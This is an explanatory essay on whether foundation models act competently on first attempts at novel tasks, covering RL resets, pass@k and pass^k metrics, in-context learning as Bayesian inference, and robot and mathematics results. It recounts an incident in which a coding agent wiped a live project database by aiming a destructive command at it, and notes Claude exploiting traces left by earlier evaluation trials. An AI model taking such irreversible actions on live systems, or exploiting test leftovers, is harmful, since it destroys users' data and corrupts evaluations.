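# Whether pretrained foundation models can act competently on first attempts at novel tasks

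## What a first attempt is, and why it cannot be rehearsed

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks its developers did not build it for. Familiar examples are the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such models were first used to answer questions, but now they also edit files, run commands, handle customers' orders and steer robot arms. Some of this work closely resembles what a model practised in training, but when a task does not, the model must rely on its broad training instead of practice, and it matters whether it can do the job properly the first time.

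The difficulty comes from how developers teach models to act. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries something, a scoring procedure rates the result, and an update to the model makes well-scored behavior more likely. The method runs on repeated outcomes. But a payment, a public announcement or a change to a live system may happen only once, and its outcome arrives too late to teach the model anything about that action. (One argument about AI catastrophe has the same shape, with much higher stakes.)

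*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that a migration is a file of commands that run in order and change how a database is organized. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* describes how, in July 2026, a developer let a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 repair the database of a personal project. By the developer's account, the agent ran a planning command that needed a second, disposable database, and gave it the address of the live one. The tool wipes the disposable database at the start of every run without asking, so it deleted all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

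This is a single self-reported incident, so it does not show how often agents do such things. It is useful because the task was so ordinary. The tool's documentation warned against this exact mistake, and people can rehearse migrations. Madden, writing for the tool's maker, describes a planned service that duplicates the live database, applies the migration to the duplicate and reports what happened. But such a rehearsal would have caught the error only if the duplicate's address had replaced the live one everywhere the agent could find it. Practising the migration on a copy does not test whether the agent will point the real command at the right place, and it gets only one attempt at that on the live system.

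### How a model learns, and where repetition comes in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other material, and the model learns to predict them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a "base model" with a broad range of information. Developers then refine the base model in post-training. They may show it examples of good work in a particular field, or use RL, with rewards that come from human judgments or automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly.

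RL involves a lot of repetition. *ROSE* (2026), a paper on the computing demands of agent training, describes the usual cycle. The developers start a group of environments in the same initial state. The model acts in each over many turns, and a separate program scores each finished run. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and the cycle starts again.

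The learning signal lies in the differences within a group. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model that learned to reason through RL, the developers drew 16 answers to each question and gave each answer an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Answers that beat the group's average become more likely, and those below it less likely. If every answer earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) describes this problem in training a planning model for robots. Each round of training covered 64 pairings of a task with a starting state, with six attempts at each (384 episodes in total), and any pairing whose six attempts earned equal rewards contributed nothing.

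With a group of one, the reward equals the group mean, so the advantage is always zero. Other RL algorithms can learn from a single run by comparing its reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward. But their update also comes after the action, so it can only help with later attempts.

Repetition also requires that somebody can put the world back. In *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a thesis on the theory of RL, the limit appears as an impossibility: an agent cannot learn to behave well in states it cannot revisit. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured what happens when resets go away. They call a state irrecoverable if no sequence of allowed actions leads from it back to the task's starting conditions. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance of falling into such a state at step $t$, the chance of still being safe after $T$ steps is

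$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} (1 - \varepsilon_t)$$

A risk of one in a thousand per step leaves about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm moved objects around a table. As the researchers moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended permanently stuck rose from 0.10 to 0.95 among agents trained without resets. Agents that got a reset after each episode never ended up stuck. When the researchers added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended stuck. The earlier runs had therefore ended stuck because the falls were irreversible, not because the task was difficult. The experiment shows how heavily RL relies on resets. But the agents were small control policies without a foundation model's background knowledge, so the experiment leaves open whether a model that had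 read about tables and gravity would have kept away from the edge.

RL is rehearsal in the ordinary sense only when it is task-specific, meaning that it trains a model on the task it will later face or on close copies. Broad RL trains the model on many varied tasks, but not on that one.

A model can also adapt without any training, by picking up a task from its input while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. If a model is given the rules of a newly invented card game and a few sample hands, any skill it shows comes from in-context learning combined with what it learned in training. Its performance is zero-shot if it gets no worked examples and has had no training on the task. Anything it reads or discovers while working still counts as context, so an agent may improve during a task it was never trained on.

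An agent is a model that pursues a goal by acting, looking at what happened and acting again. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives the model tools and memory, carries out its actions and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that any test of an agent tests the model and the harness together. A poor first attempt may therefore result from a flaw in either one.

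A task is novel if the model's training did not include its rules, setting or solution. Novelty comes in degrees. An unfamiliar shop's refund policy is slightly novel to a model that has handled refunds elsewhere, while a game with undisclosed rules is much more novel.

### Three things a first attempt can mean

In the loosest sense, a first attempt is any performance on a task the model was not trained on, even if the model gets many tries. A programmer might ask a model for a hundred versions of a function and keep whichever one passes the tests. The task is new to the model, but the 99 failures do little harm.

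From here on, "first attempt" will mean, more strictly, a single full try during which the agent may explore and correct itself. A coding agent that writes a function, sees a test fail and repairs the function before handing it over has succeeded on its first attempt. Exploring during the try is often the whole skill. Anthropic calls one such try a trial.

The strictest kind of first attempt is the one-shot action, which the agent can take once and cannot undo or retry. (Machine-learning papers also use "one-shot" in an unrelated sense, for a prompt with one worked example.) Whether an action is one-shot depends on the circumstances as much as on the action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, count a change as exactly restorable only if three conditions hold: there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent can write that state back without another person's help, and no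 outsider has seen the change or acted on it. By this test, a wiped database is exactly restorable if the developer has a complete backup and the authority to restore it, and no customer has noticed the loss. Rebuilding most of the content afterwards does not meet the test, and neither does deleting a message that people have read.

A first attempt may well contain a one-shot action. Within a single episode, the agent can read the documentation, make a copy and do a dry run before it has to take that action. So skill at exploring still helps when the final step is irrevocable, provided the agent explores first.

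Most benchmarks measure one of the two weaker things, because their designers need comparable runs and so must reset the environment each time. Anthropic advises starting every trial in a clean environment, and mentions cases in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading traces left by earlier trials. In ALFWorld and WebShop, two common test environments built around household chores and online shopping, researchers can also restore an episode exactly to any earlier point by replaying its actions, according to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026).

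Even a benchmark that includes final actions resets between runs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in simulated customer service, where an agent may modify a pending order only once per episode. Yet the designers ran each retail task more than 40 times while writing it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory across sessions, also finds that several leading benchmarks count a payment or deletion as correct if it satisfies the task, whether or not the agent kept any means of repairing it later. An agent that checks before it pays can therefore get the same score as one that guesses correctly.

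### Scoring one try and many

Three measures recur in this literature, and they can rank the same agents in opposite orders. The simplest, pass@1, is the chance of success on one try, averaged over tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, popularized pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. Yao and colleagues added pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all $k$ tries succeed. If an agent solves task $t$ with probability $p_t$ on each independent try, then, averaging over tasks,

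$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_t\left[1 - (1 - p_t)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}_t\left[p_t^{\,k}\right]$$

Nobody knows $p_t$ exactly, so researchers run each task $n$ times, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the successes $c$, and use these unbiased estimates:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_t\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

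Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs at a task, and $k$ is 2. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight runs. Both runs succeeded in 15 of these pairs, so pass^2 is about 54%. Both failed in only one pair, so each of the other 27 has at least one success, and pass@2 is about 96%.

Suppose agent A always solves six of ten tasks and never solves the other four, while agent B solves each of the ten with probability 0.6. For B, the chance of at least one success in five tries at a given task is $1 - 0.4^5$, and the chance of five successes is $0.6^5$.

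| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | about 99% | about 8% |

A leaderboard that reports pass@1 would show a tie. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to average accuracy for this reason. They propose, among other things, a consistency score, which is the average of $(2p_t - 1)^2$ over tasks. Agent A scores 1, the maximum, and agent B scores 0.04.

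Real systems fall between the two. GPT-4o, long since superseded, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on one try and about 25% on eight tries out of eight. An agent of type A would have stayed at 61%, and one of type B, with the same chance on every task, would have dropped to about 2%. Codex, the early code-writing model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of its problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure assumes somebody can pick out the right sample, since pass@k, as Chen and colleagues point out, amounts to letting an oracle who already knows the tests choose the best of $k$. They also found that low randomness in the model's output worked best when only one sample counted and high randomness when a hundred did, so the best setup for finding an answer eventually is not quite the best one for getting it right on the first try.

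Pass@k does not help with a one-shot action, because there is no second sample to choose. Pass^k measures how reliably an agent repeats the same job. That leaves pass@1, which does not distinguish A from B. Telling them apart takes repeated trials, and there are none before the first action on a task nobody has tried, so an outsider can only give either agent a 60% chance of success. The agent's own confidence could narrow this estimate if it were well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the agent is right. If both agents were calibrated, A would be sure of six tasks and decline the other four, while B could only report 60% for each task.

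### Three views of what can replace practice

Researchers disagree about what, if anything, makes up for the missing rehearsal. Some think broad pretraining is enough, because a model that has learned to predict a wide enough record of the world already has most of what an unfamiliar task requires. Unlike other researchers, they think later training mostly brings out competence the model already has.

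Others think a model must be trained to adapt, across many tasks, because knowing a great deal is different from finding out what one does not know. They look to broad reinforcement learning (RL), particularly meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to adjust quickly to new tasks. The disagreement is over whether a model has to practise exploring and changing course somewhere, even if not on the task at hand.

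The remaining view is that new tasks still need their own practice, because what a model learns in training carries over only to similar tasks. Someone who holds this view would want the agent to run the migration on a copy of the live database first, even if it had read a great deal about migrations and learned to repair many other systems.

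## The view that broad pretraining is enough

The case for pretraining begins with how hard it is to predict text. A model's training data includes recipes, court rulings, chess commentary, error logs and arguments between strangers, which can't all be predicted in the same way. To predict the next word well, the model has to infer from the opening lines what kind of document it is processing. People who think pretraining is enough see an unfamiliar task as one more such document. The model has made this kind of inference an enormous number of times in training, and they expect that practice to carry over to the new task.

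Proponents of this view usually also expect the skill to grow with scale. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, quotes a well-known statement of the idea from a 2020 essay by the writer Gwern, who argues that intelligence comes from simple learning algorithms "applied to diverse experiences" at a large enough scale. The diversity is what matters most for first attempts. If Gwern is right, a developer who wants a model to handle new tasks should train it on more data and more varied data, and need not train it specifically to handle novelty.

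### Prediction as inference about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalized this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They suppose that each document has a hidden "concept" that determines which words tend to follow which. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The concept is not labeled, but a model that identifies it will predict the rest of the document better, so training a model to predict also trains it to identify concepts. The model can then use the same skill on a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was", the language model GPT-3 put the highest probability on "Polish".

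Xie and colleagues write the model's prediction as

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution of Bayesian statistics. It averages the predictions under every possible concept, weighting each concept by its probability given the prompt.

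A toy example with two tasks shows how the average changes. Suppose a document follows each name with either the person's occupation (prior probability 0.8) or their nationality (0.2). The correct nationality follows the name with probability 0.9 under the nationality task and 0.1 under the occupation task. Each example that gives the correct nationality is nine times as likely under the nationality task, so it multiplies the odds of that task by nine.

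| Examples seen | Probability of the nationality task | Probability of "Polish" after "Marie Curie was" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Einstein, German | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Einstein, German; Gandhi, Indian | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Two observations have reversed a four-to-one prior, and the network's weights have not changed at all.

Why should a real network end up doing anything like this? Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, had given a reason two years earlier. Suppose that training picks a task $\theta$ with probability $P(\theta)$, draws a sequence $\tau$ from that task, and charges the predictor $\pi$ a penalty of $-\log \pi(\tau)$. This penalty, the log loss, is large when the predictor gave little probability to what actually happened. The average penalty is

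$$\sum_{\theta} P(\theta) \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \theta)\,\bigl[-\log \pi(\tau)\bigr] = -\sum_{\tau} P(\tau) \log \pi(\tau), \qquad P(\tau) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,P(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The right side of the first equation is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when $\pi(\tau) = P(\tau)$. So the best predictor is the mixture of all the tasks, weighted by their priors, and conditioning that mixture on past observations gives exactly the update in the table. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule or tell the model which task it is on. Developers pretrain language models with the same log loss, which is why people who hold this view say that a model learns to adapt by learning to predict.

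The theory also bounds how much a task's novelty can hurt prediction. Over a whole sequence, the Bayesian predictor's log loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the true task $\theta^*$ from the start by at most $\log_2 (1/P(\theta^*))$ bits. This bound is two bits for a task with a prior of one in four, and about 20 for a task with a prior of one in a million. Averaged over a long sequence, either amount is negligible. But most of the extra loss occurs early, while the predictor is still unsure of the task, and a first attempt consists only of that early part. An agent may be able to learn what the task is from observations instead of mistakes, but only if it can look around before acting.

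If a predictor gives a task zero prior probability, no evidence can raise it. Xie and colleagues and Ortega and colleagues both exclude this case by assuming that the true task is among those with nonzero prior probability. The broader the prior, the less restrictive this assumption is. One of Ortega and colleagues' examples is a prior over all computer programs, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. This prior rules out no computable pattern, but it makes patterns that require long programs improbable. A pretrained network has some narrower prior that nobody can write down, and much of the disagreement over first attempts is about how narrow it is.

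Some experimental evidence supports the mechanism. Xie and colleagues trained networks on a small artificial dataset in which every document had a hidden concept, and the networks learned in context. This ability depended on the data having that concept structure. A prompt that lists examples differs from an ordinary document, since a biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They proved that the predictor still settles on the right concept as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the unusual format obscures.

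It is doubtful that large language models are strictly Bayesian. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes research in which transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, matched the Bayesian predictor even on classes of functions absent from their training. But *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on drawing expert knowledge out of language models, cites evidence that they violate the martingale property. This property means that a Bayesian's forecasts should not drift in a predictable direction when the order of the data carries no information, because a Bayesian who expects to be more confident later, on average, should already be more confident. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) also reports that predictors trained with Ortega and colleagues' method got worse on sequences longer than those in training. These findings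 don't refute the view that broad pretraining is enough, since it requires models to adapt well, not perfectly. However, the result on longer sequences is a reason for caution, because it shows a learned method of inference failing outside the conditions that produced it.

### The early tests

Brown, Mann and colleagues ran the first large test in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and tested it on more than two dozen datasets without further training. Each prompt contained an instruction with no examples, one worked example, or as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively. The last score was the best yet for a model answering from memory, including models trained for the task. GPT-3 could also unscramble words and use an invented word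 in a sentence after seeing one definition. It did poorly on some reading-comprehension tests and on judging whether one statement follows from another.

Larger models often gained more from the examples than smaller ones did, as one would expect if pretraining teaches adaptation and scale improves it. But Brown and colleagues used "in-context learning" as a neutral term, and left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognizes one from its training. In the toy example, this is the difference between a task that starts with a prior of 0.2 and one that the predictor has to assemble from parts. The distinction hardly matters for most everyday uses, but it matters a great deal when a task is really new.

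Two years later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that researchers had been underestimating what models could do without examples. They put the words "Let's think step by step" before the model's answer, let it write out its reasoning, and then prompted it again for the final answer. Accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, and on the harder GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. The same sentence helped with puzzles about coin flips and shuffled objects, though not with common-sense questions. Including eight worked solutions in the prompt still gave better results, with 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K.

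A sentence that contains no information about arithmetic cannot have taught the model arithmetic, so the result supports the idea that pretrained models have more competence than a plain test shows. Kojima and colleagues' main model complicates this conclusion because it was a version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. But PaLM, a Google model without that training, improved by similar amounts, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

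*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022) extended the idea from answering questions to planning actions. The researchers used VirtualHome, a simulated household that accepts 42 basic actions such as "walk" and "open", and held back 88 of 292 household activities for testing. One language model wrote a plan, and another matched each step to the closest permitted action. The prompt could include a worked example of a different activity, so the title uses "zero-shot" more loosely than the field generally does. A large enough model could break an activity into sensible steps without further training, but its wording often fitted none of the permitted actions, so the researchers needed the matching step.

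All three results are now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the research-level mathematics problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with undisclosed rules. Language models have also gone from writing household plans to carrying them out. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks policies, the programs that turn what a robot senses into movements. In November 2026, language models held the top two places, ahead of every policy designed specifically for robots.

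### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

Robots are a harder test for this view because much of the knowledge a robot needs is not written down. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is the kind of pretraining, not pretraining itself. Most robot models start from a network trained on still images and text. Such a network can help a robot move a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because it can recognize her. But it is little help in untying a shoelace unless the robot data includes that skill, because still images do not show how laces move.

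Ye and colleagues' own model, DreamZero, starts from a 14-billion-parameter network that generates video. Given an instruction and the camera's view, it predicts a short video of the task progressing and the movements that would produce it. The robot makes those movements, real camera frames replace the predicted ones, and the cycle repeats. To connect video with movement, they trained the model on about 500 hours of people operating an AgiBot, a two-armed robot on wheels, in 22 places including homes and supermarkets.

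They then tested it on ten tasks absent from that data, among them ironing, painting and untying shoelaces. They ran each task eight times, in new places and with new objects. DreamZero averaged 39.5% task progress, a measure that gives credit for partial completion. The best rival scored 16.3%, although it had already trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots before it got the same 500 hours. Rivals that had only image-and-text pretraining and the same 500 hours stayed below 1%. This last comparison is the most informative because the robot data was identical and the computing budgets were similar. The models differed in the video pretraining and the way DreamZero used it. The rivals with extra robot data often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was.

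However, DreamZero failed to finish most of its attempts at new tasks in a separate test, where Ye and colleagues counted complete successes. Trained on a public dataset, it ran a single Franka arm through 20 tasks whose verbs did not appear in the data. With two runs per task, it averaged 49% progress but finished only nine of 40 runs (22.5%). The two rivals finished five and three. DreamZero also did much better on familiar tasks, making 62.2% progress on the AgiBot on tasks it had trained on. Some of the new tasks were also similar to familiar ones, since Ye and colleagues' definition counts folding socks as unseen for a robot that has only folded shirts.

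A general-purpose language model can also control a robot through a harness that lets it call tools and write short programs. The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes such a harness and tests it with GPT-6 Astra under unusually strict rules, which make each run very nearly a true first attempt. Nobody may explore the target task beforehand to prepare prompts or code for it, even with the objects laid out differently. The model gets no demonstrations. Each case runs once, without a reset, and the result counts whether the model succeeds or fails. During the run, the model may inspect the scene, revise its programs and try again after dropping something, but it has to continue from the scene as it left it.

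On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, Auriga averaged 57.7% success over 6,300 episodes. The same model with the benchmark's reference harness reached 22.5%. To find the source of the failures, the Auriga team ran 210 episodes in which the model could move objects along a path it chose without using the robot's arms, and success rose to 76.2%. So the model usually chose the right object and destination, but the arm missed the grasp by a few millimetres or hit the rim of a box. VirtualHome showed a similar gap between plan and action, though in a less physical form. Anthropic has likewise found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose.

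Much of Auriga's gain came from letting the model preview movements before making them. While the simulation is paused, the harness can show a planned path, the number of time steps it would take and any likely collisions. In one episode, the model found a block badly misaligned with 55 steps left. Previews showed that its first two corrections would take 95 and 57 steps, so it compressed the movement to 51 and succeeded. In a test on 50 cases, removing the preview cut successes from 42 to 36. An agent on a real robot could also preview a path, but it could not pause the objects around it while it planned, and Auriga's episodes took almost 19 minutes on average.

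The model also benefited from engineers' trial and error. Auriga went through 13 versions, and the team measured its progress on RoboDojo itself, where success across the 42 tasks rose from 36.2% at an intermediate version to 57.7% at the final one. The improvements were general tools rather than recipes for particular tasks, but failures on the same benchmark prompted them. The finished harness also succeeded in 73.2% of 250 episodes on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, which is some reassurance. However, RoboCasa365 gives the agent the source code of the success check and live readings of the conditions the check tests, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

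Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, and set it ten household and industrial tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes, against 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. Results varied widely by task. Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano and at adding numbers on an abacus. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

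These were not first attempts, because each model had five practice episodes per task before scoring began and kept the notes and code it had written. The scored episodes changed the room, the lighting, the layout and details such as the melody, so the models could not simply repeat what they had done. Practice changed the model's files but not its weights, so the test is fair evidence that a fixed model can learn a physical job from its own notes. It does not show how the model would have done the first time. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a demonstration in which GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams calls the result astonishingly good, but it came after five iterations, so the same caution applies.

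Progress on real robots has also been fast. The robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks 30 times each on two-armed robots, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of trials on average, as 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in 19.6% of trials. The newer model could unfold a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier trials. Most real-robot tasks remain unsolved, however, according to Playground. For now, a capable model often succeeds at an unfamiliar physical task on its first attempt but also often fails, and the odds depend heavily on its harness.

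### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are more clearly new to a model than robot tasks such as handling socks, which is a lot like handling shirts. During 2026 AI systems solved several long-open problems, and OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve some of them. Nobody had published a solution, so the models could not have remembered one, and specialists had already tried the obvious approaches. If pretraining gave models only a store of familiar answers, they should not have been able to solve these problems, so the results are the best evidence that models can be competent at something new.

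However, only the solutions to these problems are new to the model, which has already learned the rules of mathematics thoroughly and exactly what a proof has to do. The theory of inference over tasks therefore explains only the easy part, which is recognizing what the problem requires. The rest is search, which isn't comparable to a first attempt.

A model searching for a proof can make many attempts and keep one that passes a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The checker serves as the oracle, as a function's tests do in pass@k. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, 500 tries have about a 99.3% chance of producing at least one proof. An agent with the same 1% chance of making an irreversible payment correctly gets only one try. The mathematical results therefore show that models can solve new problems, but they give little information about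 how often a model gets a new problem right in a single try.

Someone who believes in pretraining could answer that people also draft in private before they act, and that a model that can think through many possibilities only needs to carry out the last step in public. This is a fair argument where a private check reliably predicts what will happen. In mathematics the check is completely reliable, because an argument that passes it is a proof. Outside mathematics, a plan can pass the check and still fail. A rehearsed database migration can still go to the wrong address, and a robot can still drop a lettuce while following a planned path that is clear of obstacles.

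### Models that have had more than pretraining

The most serious objection is that the mathematics scores, the Auriga results and the best humanoid score do not test pretraining alone. They came from GPT-6 Astra or its successor, and OpenAI attributes Astra to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Robot models may develop the same way as language models. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects large-scale imitation of recorded behavior to come first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards.

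The usual defence of this view is that RL mostly brings out competence the model already gained in pretraining. Kojima and colleagues' experiment makes this believable, since adding one sentence to the prompt quadrupled a score. But a high score after RL cannot confirm it, because the model would score the same whether RL had brought out existing competence or created it.

Models trained without RL are a cleaner test of whether pretraining is enough, but their results are less impressive. GPT-3 had no RL, and its abilities were modest by current standards. Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero to predict both video and recorded movements, without any reward for succeeding. Its pretraining on video clearly helped it with tasks it had never practised, but it finished fewer than a quarter of its unfamiliar tasks on the Franka arm. RL can't be credited with the whole difference between that figure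 and Auriga's, because the robots, tasks and harnesses also differed. Researchers have to compare the same model before and after RL to find out how much of its competence on new tasks comes from pretraining.

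## The view that adaptation must be trained across many tasks

Supporters of broad RL doubt that pretraining teaches a model to find out what it does not know, because predicting text gives it no practice in choosing which evidence to collect. A predictor is given its evidence, as when the sentences about Einstein and Gandhi were already in the prompt. An agent has to choose what evidence to collect, and collecting it may take time, cost money or break objects.

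Much of the training data also leaves out how people found their solutions. A migration guide lists the commands that worked, but usually not how its author found out why others failed. A model that learns to continue such guides may write confident instructions without noticing when one doesn't apply.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers found in 2024 that language models did not explore robustly without substantial help. Newer models explore far better. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has succeeded at games with undisclosed rules, but its training included RL, so that success fits either view.

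### Rewarding adaptation itself

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent by rewarding it for adapting. The developers choose a distribution $p(M)$ over tasks, each with its own rules and rewards. The training software draws a task $M$, lets the agent attempt it $N$ times in a row, and then draws another. It resets the world after every attempt but wipes the agent's memory only when the task changes. Papers use "trial" and "episode" in opposite senses, so from now on a trial is one attempt at a task and a block is all $N$ attempts at it.

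The agent's weights $\theta$ change so as to raise the total reward over the block:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t^{(n)}\right], \qquad a_t^{(n)} \sim \pi_\theta\bigl(\,\cdot \mid h_t^{(n)}\bigr)$$

Here $r_t^{(n)}$ is the reward at step $t$ of trial $n$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that chooses the action $a_t^{(n)}$. The history $h_t^{(n)}$ holds everything the agent has seen, done and earned since the block began, including on earlier trials. (In practice, developers also discount later rewards slightly.)

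This formula rewards exploration only indirectly. The task is hidden and keeps changing, so no fixed routine does well on every task, and an agent that learns something useful on the first trial can earn more reward on the others.

The value of $N$ matters a great deal for first attempts. If $N = 1$, only the first trial counts, although the agent may still have to look around during it. If $N = 6$, training can favor an agent that does worse on the first trial in order to do better on the other five.

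### What an action is worth

The ideal that meta-RL aims at is older than neural networks. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, describe it as a "Bayes-adaptive" problem, in which the agent's uncertainty becomes part of the situation it has to manage. Let $s$ be the state of the world and $b$ the agent's belief, meaning the probability it gives to each possible task after what it has seen. With $k$ actions left, the value of acting as well as possible is

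$$V_k(s, b) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, r + V_{k-1}(s', b') \,\bigr], \qquad V_0 = 0$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $b'$ is the belief after a Bayesian update. An action can therefore be valuable in two ways. It can earn a reward $r$ now, or it can lead to a better-informed belief $b'$ that makes later actions more profitable. Information has no value of its own in this scheme. It is worth having only if the agent can use it in the time left.

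A two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers, shows what follows from this. Suppose lever A always pays 0.6, while lever B has a 0.4 chance of being a lever that always pays 1 and otherwise always pays nothing. Pulling B once reveals which it is.

An agent that always pulls A earns $0.6N$ over $N$ pulls. An agent that starts with B keeps pulling it if it pays, and otherwise switches to A, so on average it earns

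$$0.4 \times N + 0.6 \times 0.6(N-1) = 0.76N - 0.36$$

| Pulls allowed | Always A | B first | Better first pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.16 | A |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.92 | B |
| 10 | 6.00 | 7.24 | B |

Choosing B is a mistake when the agent has only one pull but correct when it has three, even though B still earns 0.2 less than A on average on the first pull. Someone who saw only the first of the three pulls would think an agent that chose B was worse than one that chose A, when it is actually better.

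To bring the example closer to a one-shot action, suppose the agent gets only one pull but can give up some reward to look inside lever B first. Looking raises the expected reward from the pull from 0.6 to $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.76$, so it is worthwhile if the agent gives up less than 0.16. Reading the documentation before a database migration is worthwhile for the same reason, even though reading it does not migrate anything.

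Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, tested whether a network could learn to make such a sacrifice. Their bandit had eleven levers and allowed five pulls. One lever, different in every block, paid 5, and nine others paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount revealed which lever paid 5. On the first pull, the eleventh lever pays 0.55 on average, and each of the others pays 1.4. Over five pulls, an agent that starts with the eleventh lever averages 20.55, while one that searches the other ten until it finds the best one averages 11. The trained network learned to pull the informative lever once and the best lever from then on.

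Nobody can compute the Bayes-adaptive solution for realistic tasks, because the agent would have to plan over every belief it might come to hold. A common shortcut is posterior sampling, in which the agent randomly picks a possible task according to its belief, acts as if that were the real task, and later picks again. In Zintgraf and colleagues' example, an agent searches a grid for a hidden goal. The Bayes-adaptive agent sweeps the possible squares in order and can go straight to the goal from the second trial on. An agent using posterior sampling crosses the grid to one guess after another, often revisiting squares, and takes six trials to reach the same level. VariBAD, which trains a network to keep an approximate belief and act on it, reaches that level by the third trial.

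### Learning by reward and learning by imitation

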